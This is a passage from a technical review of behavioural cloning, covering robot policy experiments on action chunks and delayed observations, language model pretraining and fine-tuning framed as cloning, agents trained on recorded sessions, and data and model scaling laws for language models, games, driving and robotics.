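Another of their tests gives the usual explanation more support. With human demonstrations of tool hanging, flow beat squared error by 78% to 58%. When they replaced those demonstrations with recordings of a trained policy that always took the same action in the same situation, the gap shrank by more than half, to 72% against 64%. This suggests that variation between demonstrations does cause some of the difficulty, but flow must also have some other advantage, since it still did better without that variation.

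To find the other advantage, the team reduced flow to two steps. The network guesses the action, then receives that guess, slightly scaled down, and improves it. In training, the second step starts from the recorded action with a little noise mixed in, so the network learns to correct imperfect guesses. Both steps use squared error, and the policy has no randomness when it acts, so it always takes the same action from the same observation. It still performed about as well as flow. Adding noise in training without the second step did not improve on ordinary squared error, and adding the second step without noise made the results worse.

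The benefit seems to appear in unfamiliar situations. The methods had similar prediction errors on held-out recordings, but when Pan and colleagues moved the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, the flow and two-step policies produced actions more like those the demonstrators had taken nearby. The researchers do not know why. *Demystifying diffusion policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a diffusion policy works much like a lookup table, finding the training image closest to the current one and recalling the action that went with it. An action recalled this way would come from one demonstration rather than a blend of several.

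These results do not eliminate the averaging problem. Pan and colleagues trained a squared-error network on a small example with two different actions recorded at exactly the same point, and it output an action midway between them, as the arithmetic predicts. Most of their benchmarks cover one task with relatively few demonstrations. Larger collections contain more people who do the same task in different ways, and Pan and colleagues leave open what happens when a policy trains on those.

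### OCBench

Park and Levine built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm, because researchers can rarely record enough data to find out whether a problem would disappear with more. The tasks include stacking blocks, opening drawers and windows, solving the Tower of Hanoi and knocking down bowling pins.

The demonstrations come from programs that imitate how people move. For each attempt, a program picks random points for the hand to pass through and joins them with a smooth curve. It also varies the grip, speed and overall strategy, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers from it. One graphics processor can simulate up to 200,000 steps a second, so a policy can train on a constant supply of new demonstrations, and its failures cannot be due to a shortage of data. Park and Levine also use OCBench to study overfitting and model size. They acknowledge that the programs only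 approximate human demonstrators.

They benchmarked squared error, flow matching and learned tokens on fixed sets of at least 10,000 demonstrations. When the task was to move a single block, the three methods succeeded 88%, 90% and 89% of the time. When the demonstrations opened a drawer and a window in random order, the success rates were 65%, 73% and 88%. That fits the averaging explanation, since the same starting position leads to two different actions. But all three methods did poorly on a longer task with the same kinds of objects, where flow matching succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 10% for squared error and 23% for tokens. Each figure comes from two training runs, so small differences mean little.

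### Action chunks

So far the policy could have been choosing one action at a time. Most robot policies now predict an action chunk, which is a block of k future actions:

π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | oₜ).

The robot carries out some or all of the block of actions before the policy uses a new observation. Nearly every large robot policy since 2023 has worked this way, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). For example, the policies of Allshire and colleagues predict 30 actions at a time, which cover one second of movement.

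One drawback of chunks is that if a cup slips, the robot continues with its old plan until the next observation. An advantage is that they save time, because the robot does not have to wait for the network before every action. But chunks improve results even in simulators that pause while the network computes, so saving time cannot be the only reason they help.

One explanation is that chunks leave fewer chances for error. A task of 1,000 actions requires 1,000 decisions from a single-step policy, but only 40 from a policy that carries out 25 actions at a time. If each decision risks leading the robot into an unfamiliar situation, making fewer decisions should reduce the total risk. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* by proving that chunks can prevent exponential error growth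 under certain conditions.

The other explanation is that people follow plans that a single observation does not reveal. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer. When the gripper reaches the handle, the demonstrator pauses for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changes during this time, so the current observation does not show how long the pause has lasted.

Suppose the demonstrator always waits for nine steps and pulls on the tenth. A single-step policy learns to wait with probability 0.9 and pull with probability 0.1. If it samples its actions, it has a 41% chance of pulling within the first five steps, perhaps before the grip is firm, and a 12% chance of still waiting after twenty. If it always takes the most probable action, it never pulls. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions as the gripper arrives can include the whole pause and the pull in that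 chunk.

### Testing the two explanations

Park and Levine compared single-step policies with chunked policies, which carried out 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement. The single-step policies almost completely failed at moving a block and at a single-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi, even with a constant supply of new demonstrations. The chunked policies did far better.

They then tried a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from zero to nine steps earlier, chosen at random each time. This policy did worse than chunks but recovered much of the lost performance, even though it makes as many decisions as the single-step policy. Making fewer decisions therefore cannot account for the whole benefit of chunks.

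In another experiment, the demonstration program made a new random plan at every step. Its movements no longer depended on what it had done earlier, so there was no hidden plan for the clone to miss. The gap between single-step and chunked policies narrowed but did not close. Park and Levine conclude that errors and hidden plans may both contribute to it.

Lazzati and colleagues proposed using delayed observations and tested the idea on human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent for two sets of simulated tasks, Libero-90 and Libero-10, and four individual tasks from robomimic. The delayed policies choose a new action at every step, as the single-step policy does.

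| Task | Single-step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Moving a can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Placing a square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Two-arm transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool hanging | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a policy with a fixed delay did better than one that output actions in chunks, partly because it can capture pauses. An observation from half a second ago may show the gripper still approaching the drawer, so the policy can infer roughly when to pull. Across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues predicted a person's action most accurately from the observation ten steps earlier, rather than from the current one.

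Pauses and plans did not explain everything. The tasks where old observations most improved prediction were not, in general, the tasks where chunks most improved success. In some tasks a single-step policy predicted the recorded actions as well as a chunked policy but still failed more often when it controlled the robot. Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations also help because the robot has had less time to drift from the demonstrations, so the policy's input is more similar to the training data. On this account, chunks reduce compounding error mainly because they rely on older observations, and less because they reduce the number of decisions.

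On tool hanging, a fixed delay succeeded in only 51.6% of trials, against 75.2% for chunks. Choosing the delay at random raised success to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues compare the effect to an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel out. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from many different past observations, and a random delay uses all these predictions. To test the comparison, they trained several chunked policies separately and combined them. Success rose to 87.6% on tool hanging and from 12.6% to 41.5% on two-arm transport. On a real robot, random delays did at least as well as chunks in three tasks, with 50 trials of each.

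Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on hidden plans. Their policies always predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot carried out before the next observation. The main task was to screw a leg onto a table. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best when the robot carried out six actions. The best number fell to one when the demonstrations came from a program whose actions depended only on the current and previous observations, which the policy also received. When the researchers added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program, it was again better to carry out several actions. Human and programmed demonstrations differed in the same way on three other tasks.

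When policies observed too often, the robot would repeatedly line up with the table leg and back off, without ever picking it up. A demonstrator might have made each movement from the same position, but the policy could not track how many times it had already made that movement. A longer chunk of actions carries the robot through to the next stage.

Errors mattered more when data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the program without pauses, the best number of actions was four instead of one. With 200 or more, adding data barely changed the best number. This is hard to reconcile with OCBench, where single-step policies lagged behind even though they constantly received new demonstrations and replanned at every step.

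The control rate may explain part of the disagreement. OCBench uses 50 actions a second, while Lazzati and colleagues ran their main experiments at 15 to 20. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunks, but performance improved considerably when they treated each group of five actions as one. A person guiding a robot by eye corrects their movement perhaps two to ten times a second, so at 50 actions a second many consecutive actions belong to a single decision. A policy that chooses each action separately can break up a movement the person made as a whole.

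The experiments most strongly support the idea that chunks help a policy follow plans that the current observation does not reveal. They also support the idea that chunks help by reducing compounding error, particularly when there is little data. However, the success of delayed policies is evidence against the simple version of this second idea, in which chunks help because they require fewer decisions.

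If hidden plans are the main problem, a policy that receives more of the past should be able to observe more often. Zeng and colleagues found that in the table task, policies trained on human demonstrations did best carrying out only one or two actions at a time when they received 16 or 20 recent observations instead of two. The same approach helped real robots shake a single pill out of a bottle and slide a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag, both of which require quick reactions. In OCBench, however, giving a policy the preceding half-second could lower its success rate, even though the policy predicted the demonstrations more accurately.

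## Language model pretraining as behavioural cloning

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, as many robot policies choose their actions, and each choice can depend on a lot of earlier text. Developers pretrain the model to predict each token from the ones before it in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. Each part of this procedure corresponds to a part of cloning a driver's behaviour.

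| | Cloning a driver | Pretraining a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Camera image and speed | The text so far |
| Action | Steering angle and pedals | The next token |
| Policy | A network that gives probabilities to movements | A network that gives probabilities to tokens |
| Demonstrator | The driver | Whoever wrote the text |
| What the world does | Moves the car and the traffic | Adds the token to the text |
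| Trajectory | One drive | One document |

Foster and colleagues formalise this correspondence. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) and *PRISE* (2024) both call next-token prediction a special case of behavioural cloning. *PRISE* is a robotics paper that compresses robot movements using token merging, a technique from language models.

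### From the chain rule to the cloning loss

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where t runs from 1 to T. The rule holds for any distribution over texts, so predicting one token at a time does not restrict what a model can represent. As with the recorded drives, taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

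−log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Now write oₜ for the text before position t, aₜ for the token at that position, and π for the network with parameters θ. The right-hand side becomes

Σ −log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ),

which is the loss for cloning a driver.

The match is even slightly closer for text than for driving. The probability of a recorded drive includes terms for how the tyres and traffic behave, which engineers have to drop to get the cloning loss. In a text, the next situation is certain to be the old text plus the token the author chose, so the corresponding terms all equal 1 and add nothing to the loss. The cloning loss on a document is therefore exactly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the document.

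Suppose a news report begins "The council shut the" and continues "bridge for repairs". If each word is one token and the model gives the three new tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.92 nats, or 3.22 in total. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.04, and −log 0.04 is also 3.22.

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Here the average loss is 1.07, so the perplexity is about 2.92. A model that always chose among 2.92 equally likely tokens, if that were possible, would have the same loss. A single token with a low predicted probability can raise perplexity sharply. If the model had given "repairs" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.4, the perplexity would have been 10.

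No model can reduce the perplexity of real text to 1, because people who have written the same words so far go on to write different ones, just as drivers at the junction make different choices.

### Teacher forcing

During training, a language model predicts each token from the author's text, not from its own earlier predictions. After "The council shut the", it might give "road" the highest probability. If the author wrote "bridge", the loss is still calculated on "bridge", and the model predicts the following token from "The council shut the bridge". Researchers call this teacher forcing, a term that *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Similarly, a model trained on recorded drives receives the next recorded observation regardless of the steering it predicted.

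Teacher forcing makes training on very large collections practical. All the inputs exist before training starts, so a computer can work on the third token without waiting for the model's prediction of the second. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that can process every position in a passage at once. A restriction inside the network lets the prediction at position 500 use only the first 499 tokens. One pass through a passage of 1,000 tokens therefore gives 1,000 predictions, each with its own loss. To write 1,000 tokens, by contrast, the model has to run 1,000 times, because each token it produces becomes part of the next input.

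The model never trains on text containing its own mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "comfort zone". The usual name for the resulting problem is exposure bias.

### One network for words and movements

Because the loss is the same for text and recorded actions, one network can train on both together. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind model trained this way. The researchers represented pieces of words as the whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, and sorted continuous values, such as joint torques, into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. Each episode of a game or robot task became one sequence of tokens, with each observation followed by the action taken.

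The team multiplied the loss at each position by a mask, which was 1 for text and logged actions and 0 for everything else, so the network received camera images and joint positions as input but was not trained to predict them. Each training step covered 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million positions.

Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 604 tasks, including captioning images, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of them. In most of the control tasks, the expert that Gato imitated was a program trained by reinforcement learning.

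### Finished texts

A robot's log contains the operator's movements in the order they happened, including the hesitations, whereas a web page contains only the finished text. Its author may have written the first sentence last, deleted three paragraphs and spent an hour on a calculation that appears as a single number. The model learns to produce the words in reading order, which may not be the order the author wrote them in, and without the deleted text or intermediate steps.

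Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, argue that this is one reason language models need so much text. They tested whether restoring some of the missing thought would help. They split mathematical web pages into pieces and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to generate the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each piece. They then inserted these passages into the pages and further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result, using the ordinary next-token loss. This model solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the original pages.

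Much of that gain does not depend on recovering the author's thoughts. A third model, trained on synthetic paraphrases in the style of step-by-step reasoning, reached 19.4%, six percentage points below the model trained with inserted thoughts. In another experiment, a small model learned to write the thoughts itself, trained on them and improved over at least three rounds, so the method does not always need a stronger model.

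*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses almost the same instructions to insert thoughts into web documents. Like the explanations that Lu and colleagues added to software tutorials, these thoughts are guesses by a model that has already been given the outcome.

### Unnamed authors

A robot dataset may have a few dozen operators. A pretraining collection has millions of authors, who disagree about facts and write for different purposes, and most pages carry no reliable label for who wrote them. Allshire and colleagues could improve T-shirt folding by giving their policy an operator's code. A language model has to get the equivalent information from the text so far. If w stands for a possible author, the best prediction is

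π(a | o) = Σ P(w | o) π_w(a | o),

where the sum runs over authors, P(w | o) is the probability that w is the author given the text so far, and π_w gives the probabilities of w's next token. A network doesn't have to compute this sum explicitly, but it can't reach the lowest loss without using the same evidence.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of the encyclopedia's authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and one third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each article consisted of ten statements by one unnamed author. Of the new articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with an author who believed A, 33% with one who believed B, and 36% only with one who believed both. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself,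 the network had learned that a single article usually does not mix A and B at random.

Andreas then trained a simple classifier to read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token. It was right 98% of the time, which may be close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose each token is one statement, and A and B are equally large and do not overlap. An author who believes both will open with five statements from the same set with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or 1/16, and the best guess is wrong only in that case. These authors write a third of the articles, so the best possible classifier has an error rate of 1/48, or an accuracy of 97.9%. When Andreas set the internal state to its average value for articles by believers in A, 89% of the network's output consisted of statements from A.

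The paper also describes evidence from real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The value of one unit in the network came to predict, with 92% accuracy, whether a review was favourable. Setting that value by hand made the network write praise or complaints. Larger models still did not reliably write as one consistent author. In a passage written by a version of GPT-3, the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but also remembered her always making it for them in childhood.

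In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to fictional characters. They give the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each character knows and wants, and of the person telling the story. The author may know things that the earlier text doesn't reveal, and the model then has to average its predictions over what those things might be.

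### Tokens nobody chose

Some text has no demonstrator in the ordinary sense. Andreas notes that training data includes the output of automated processes. In a bug report, for example, an engineer may paste 200 lines of server output. The engineer chose to include the output, but nobody chose the error codes and times in it. The log loss counts these tokens the same way as the engineer's own sentences.

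When a model is trained to clone a driver, events on the road are part of the observation. The clone has to predict how the driver responds when a lorry pulls out, but not that the lorry will pull out. Language model pretraining does not separate observations from actions, so the model learns to predict events as well as people. To predict a server log well, for example, it has to learn something about servers.

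The formal equivalence still holds, because Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any distribution over sequences. But the expert is then the whole process that put the text on the web, so a low loss is not always evidence that the model has copied anybody's behaviour.

Text is also a simpler environment than a road when the model writes alone, because the model's own tokens completely determine the next situation. When the model asks a user a question or sends a query to a search engine, the reply comes from outside, and the same query may return a different reply tomorrow. The probability of the whole exchange then includes terms for how the world responds, as the probability of a drive does.

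### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues documents, and a question in a document is not always followed by a good answer. Developers can work around this by choosing the text that comes before the question. Marks and colleagues mention an early assistant that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. In the sum over authors, these samples raise the probability that a helpful person is writing.

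Supervised fine-tuning, which Baker and colleagues used on their Minecraft policy, changes the network instead. For an assistant, the demonstrations are the answers developers want, and the loss usually counts only the assistant's tokens:

−Σ mᵢ log π(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁; θ).

Here z is the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. The mask mᵢ is 1 if the assistant produced token i and 0 if it came from the user, the developer's instructions or a tool. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which includes a method for training models to solve physics problems with tools, stresses that this mask is separate from the one that controls what the network can use as input. The network can still use a tool's reply in every later prediction, but the reply's tokens don't count towards the loss.

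Suppose a session consists of a 40-token question, a 10-token search command, 500 tokens of search results and a 50-token answer. The mask leaves only the 60 tokens of the search command and answer in the loss. Without it, five sixths of the tokens in the loss would be search results, and the model would be trained to make up web pages. The mask restores the distinction between observation and action that is absent from pretraining. Reed and colleagues used the same technique for Gato.

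Fine-tuning can work with few demonstrations. Shen and colleagues cite LIMA, which got good results from about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. A common explanation is that the model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly determines which of them it uses and in what style.

Shen and colleagues object to giving every assistant token the same weight. Routine words take up most of the training because they greatly outnumber the few tokens that decide whether an argument is correct. They argue for weighting tokens by importance, and group many recent methods under this approach. The ordinary mask is the simplest case, with weights of only 0 and 1. Some of the methods also use negative weights to make bad tokens less likely, which goes beyond cloning because it doesn't copy a demonstrator's choice.

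### Agents trained on recorded sessions

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe their first training stage as "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)". The OpenAI team built a text-based web browser with commands to search, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage. People used it to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a forum where users ask for simple explanations. GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it could not operate the browser because it had not learned the command format. The researchers fine-tuned it using the people's commands as labels.

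At every step, the clone received a new written summary containing the question, the current page and a few other details. It had no other memory of what it had done. In a later stage that was not cloning, Nakano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used it to pick the best of 64 answers by the clone. People preferred the chosen answers to the clone's ordinary ones 68% of the time.

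Developers still train agents this way, and *TOOLCAD* (2026), a paper on agents that operate design software, uses the two names for the method interchangeably. The demonstrators are now often other language models. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) fine-tunes on 30,395 recorded sessions, each with the task, the tool calls and the tools' replies, and excludes the replies from the loss. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) arranges each session as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation, and formats the observations as user messages, so an ordinary program for fine-tuning on conversations can train an agent without modification. These recordings include the thoughts that a web page leaves out, at least as the demonstrating model wrote them.

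Machine demonstrators also make mistakes. The MiroThinker paper reports that even strong models repeated themselves, misspelled tool names, called nonexistent tools and did not retry after errors. A model trained to imitate the raw sessions would learn these habits.

Removing every mistake also has a drawback. *OpenCUA* (2025) collected 22,625 sessions of people using desktop computers, with a program that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background. Unlike earlier projects, it did not require faultless demonstrations, on the grounds that a model trained only on perfect sessions cannot learn to notice an error and recover from it. A developer can train the model on the recovery but not the mistake by setting the loss mask to 0 for a wrong click and 1 for the correction that follows.

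Collections of recordings of people using computers are still much smaller than collections of text. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes its video collection as the largest open one of experts using desktop software. It contains about 55 hours of video, covering 10,000 tasks in 87 applications. Recordings are also harder to reuse than text. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) points out that a click at certain coordinates makes sense only on the page as it looked at that moment, so a model trained to copy raw clicks may fail when the layout changes. The paper favours extracting more general skills from the recordings.

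### Walking as next-token prediction

Roboticists have also borrowed from language modelling. In *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*, Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to control the humanoid robot Digit by treating recordings of movement as sentences. Like a pretrained language model, and unlike Gato, the network had to predict everything in the sequence, including the next sensor readings as well as the next motor command.

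The tokens here were lists of continuous numbers, and the loss was squared error. When the robot walks, software carries out the predicted command, throws away the predicted sensor readings and gives the network the real ones.

Predicting everything let the team use recordings with no actions in them. They drew on four sources:

- A policy trained by reinforcement learning supplied 10,000 simulated walks of ten seconds each, nearly 28 hours in total, with every motor command.
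- The robot manufacturer's own controller supplied 20,000 more walks. It works with a different kind of command, so the team kept only the sensor readings.
- Motion-capture recordings supplied about 1,000 examples of people standing, walking and running, which software converted to the robot's proportions.
- YouTube videos supplied further human movements, after software had estimated the position of the body in three dimensions.

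When a recording had no commands, the researchers put a placeholder in the input and left the missing commands out of the loss. Training on all four sources produced more accurate walking than training on the complete recordings alone.

The robot walked around San Francisco over a week, on pavements, asphalt, tiles and dirt, without any training on real-world walking. In simulation it kept closer to the commanded path than the reinforcement learning policy that had supplied the motor commands in its training data. It could also walk backwards at up to half a metre per second, although none of the recordings with motor commands showed this. But some recordings of the manufacturer's controller, which lacked motor commands, did show backward walking, so the network had probably trained on the sensor readings and had to supply only the commands.

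Radosavovic and colleagues also compared 14 versions of the model and found that those with lower prediction error followed commands more accurately, with a correlation of 0.87. They measured prediction error on held-out recordings of the reinforcement learning policy on flat ground. The correlation may be weaker for tasks where a small error leads to a very different situation.

A network trained to predict only the motor commands, as in ordinary behavioural cloning, had an average tracking error of 0.335. Training it to predict the sensor readings too, which are tokens nobody chose, reduced the error to 0.305. The researchers suggest that the extra predictions teach the network more about how the body and the ground behave. Networks did almost equally well whether they trained on all the data at once or first learned to predict sensor readings and then learned the commands from the complete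 recordings. The second approach resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The networks were tiny compared with language models, with one to eight million parameters, and walking was their only task.

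## What more data and larger models change

The networks that controlled the walking robot had at most eight million parameters. Other teams have trained clones hundreds of times larger, some of them on years of recordings, and many describe the benefit with a power law. Generalist uses this form for its robots:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α.

L is the prediction error on held-out data and D is the amount of training data. Researchers choose the constants D_c and α to fit their measurements. D_c is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α determines how fast the error falls.

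Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), whatever the value of D_c. If α is 0.1, each doubling multiplies the error by 0.933, a reduction of 6.7%. A model with an error of 0.500 after training on 1,000 hours of recordings would have an error of 0.467 with 2,000 hours. The next 6.7% reduction would take another 2,000 hours, and the one after that another 4,000. Halving the original error would take ten doublings, or about a million hours in total. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so developers can train a few small models and extend the line to estimate what a larger project would achieve.

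This formula lets the loss approach zero, which cannot happen when people act differently in the same situation. At the junction, for example, no model could achieve a loss below 0.611 nats. Many fits therefore add a constant, E, for the part of the loss that no amount of data removes. If E is 0.300 in the example above, only the remaining 0.200 shrinks, and doubling the data reduces the total from 0.500 to 0.487.

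### Language models in 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found power laws linking a language model's loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's group favoured larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, a developer would make both about 3.2 times larger.

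Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, attribute the earlier advice largely to how the 2020 study counted parameters. The study left out the parameters that convert tokens into the network's internal numbers, which make up a large share of a small model.

### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the losses of the company's pretrained models, before any further training, on held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 per token and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results on open problems in mathematics. If the figures are in nats, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

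The loss began to fall faster in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's data on 13 models by date for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two straight lines fitted the points, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

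A single power law would not produce that bend if OpenAI had increased its data and computing at a steady rate. Each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, so the yearly fall should shrink. Either the company scaled up faster in 2026 or its methods improved. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has already contributed to the design of its most recent models. A forum commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a larger computing budget at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly due to OpenAI catching up and may not last.

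In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. That fits gw's account. thezvi also passes on two doubts about the measurements. The held-out dataset is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits a file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the whole file equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. Without a correction, progress around that time would look slower than it was. This could make the later fall in loss seem more sudden, but it would not explain the fall itself.

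Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what developers do to a model afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes the same limitation but still considers loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

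It is much less useful for predicting particular abilities. OpenAI concedes that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss, though it expects further major ones at 0.68 to 0.70. Nobody knows the value of E, the unavoidable part of the loss, for OpenAI's code either. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss if E is 0.60, but only 13% if E is 0.30.

### Games and driving

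Pearce and colleagues, at Microsoft, looked for the same kind of law in 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a video game in which two teams of four fight. They trained transformers of different sizes to predict the players' next controller actions from the screen and the preceding actions. They had enough data that no model had to train on the same recording twice.

In one design, a small network condensed each screen image into a single item before the transformer received it. The lowest loss for a given amount of computation, C, then followed

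L = c₀C^(−0.31) + 3.56,

where c₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation roughly halves the part of the loss above 3.56. The best way to use the extra computation was to make the network 4.6 times larger and the amount of data 2.2 times larger.

A second design turned each image into 540 tokens, and the balance was reversed. Ten times the computation called for a network only about twice as large but nearly five times as much data. This result is less certain, because small networks were still improving when the computing budget ran out. But both designs used recordings of the same game, so a developer can't assume that the best ratio of data to parameters will match that of language models, or even that of another clone of the same players.

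*DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers with between 1.5 million and 1.4 billion parameters to predict a human driver's next action from a map and a list of nearby road users' positions and movements. The training data was 120 million short segments of human driving, selected from millions of miles recorded by the robotaxi company Cruise. The loss followed a power law in the amount of data, with α = 0.102, so doubling the data cut the loss by 6.8%.

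Huang and colleagues estimate that reducing their best loss by another 10% would take 350 million more segments, bringing the total to nearly four times what they had. The exponent alone implies 2.8 times as much data. Their estimate is probably higher because their best model's loss was already a few percent below the fitted line, which averages over networks of different sizes.

Larger networks helped only when there was enough data. With up to 21 million segments, network size hardly mattered. With 42 million segments, the loss improved as networks grew to 12 million parameters, and with all 120 million segments, it improved up to 94 million parameters. Still larger networks brought no further improvement and eventually overfitted, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

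The team also had a network with 26 million parameters plan paths through recorded scenes. When the network was trained on 120 million segments instead of 2.2 million, its planned paths left the road 80% less often and ran into stationary road users 80% less often. The fitted law predicts that the loss falls by only about a third over that range. Most driving is routine, so a model can become much better at the rare difficult moments without much effect on its average loss. The 80% reductions were measured on planned paths, so they don't show how much less often the network would make these errors in rollouts.

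### Robots

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how well robots performed their tasks. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat.

In one experiment, people demonstrated each task about 120 times with each of 32 objects in the same room. The researchers trained 21 policies per task, varying the number of objects and the number of demonstrations per object. They tested every policy in five trials with each of eight new objects. A tester scored each step, and the researchers chose the policy for each trial at random to limit bias.

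With eight training objects, the policies scored over 0.8 out of 1 on new objects, and with 32 they scored over 0.9. Adding demonstrations of each object made less difference than adding objects. Training on 15 demonstrations per bottle was almost as good as training on 120 when there were 32 bottles, but noticeably worse when there were only eight.

New rooms were harder than new objects, but performance similarly improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments, while extra demonstrations in each one soon stopped helping. Lin and colleagues recommend about 32 environments, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each, for a total of 1,600. To test the recommendation, four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of folding towels and unplugging chargers. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new environments. Each policy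 learned a single task, so the experiment does not show how much data a robot would need to do tasks that nobody had demonstrated.

Generalist studied much larger networks for its model GEN-0, measuring their error in predicting the next action on a long task kept out of training. Networks with one billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with six and seven billion continued to benefit from more data. The company calls this failure to absorb more data "ossification". Researchers had already seen it in much smaller language models, with around ten million parameters. Generalist concludes that physical skill requires more computation than abstract reasoning. That goes beyond the experiment, which only compared robot networks with each other. The experiment does show that adding recordings can help little if the network is too small. DriveGPT's developers had a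 related result, finding little benefit from a larger network when they had too few recordings.

The company then pretrained models on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining reduced prediction error on every set, and a power law described the trend. On real robots, more pretraining also raised the average success rate in blind comparisons, including when fine-tuning used 5.6 hours of recordings. The highest rates, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining collection with more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks.

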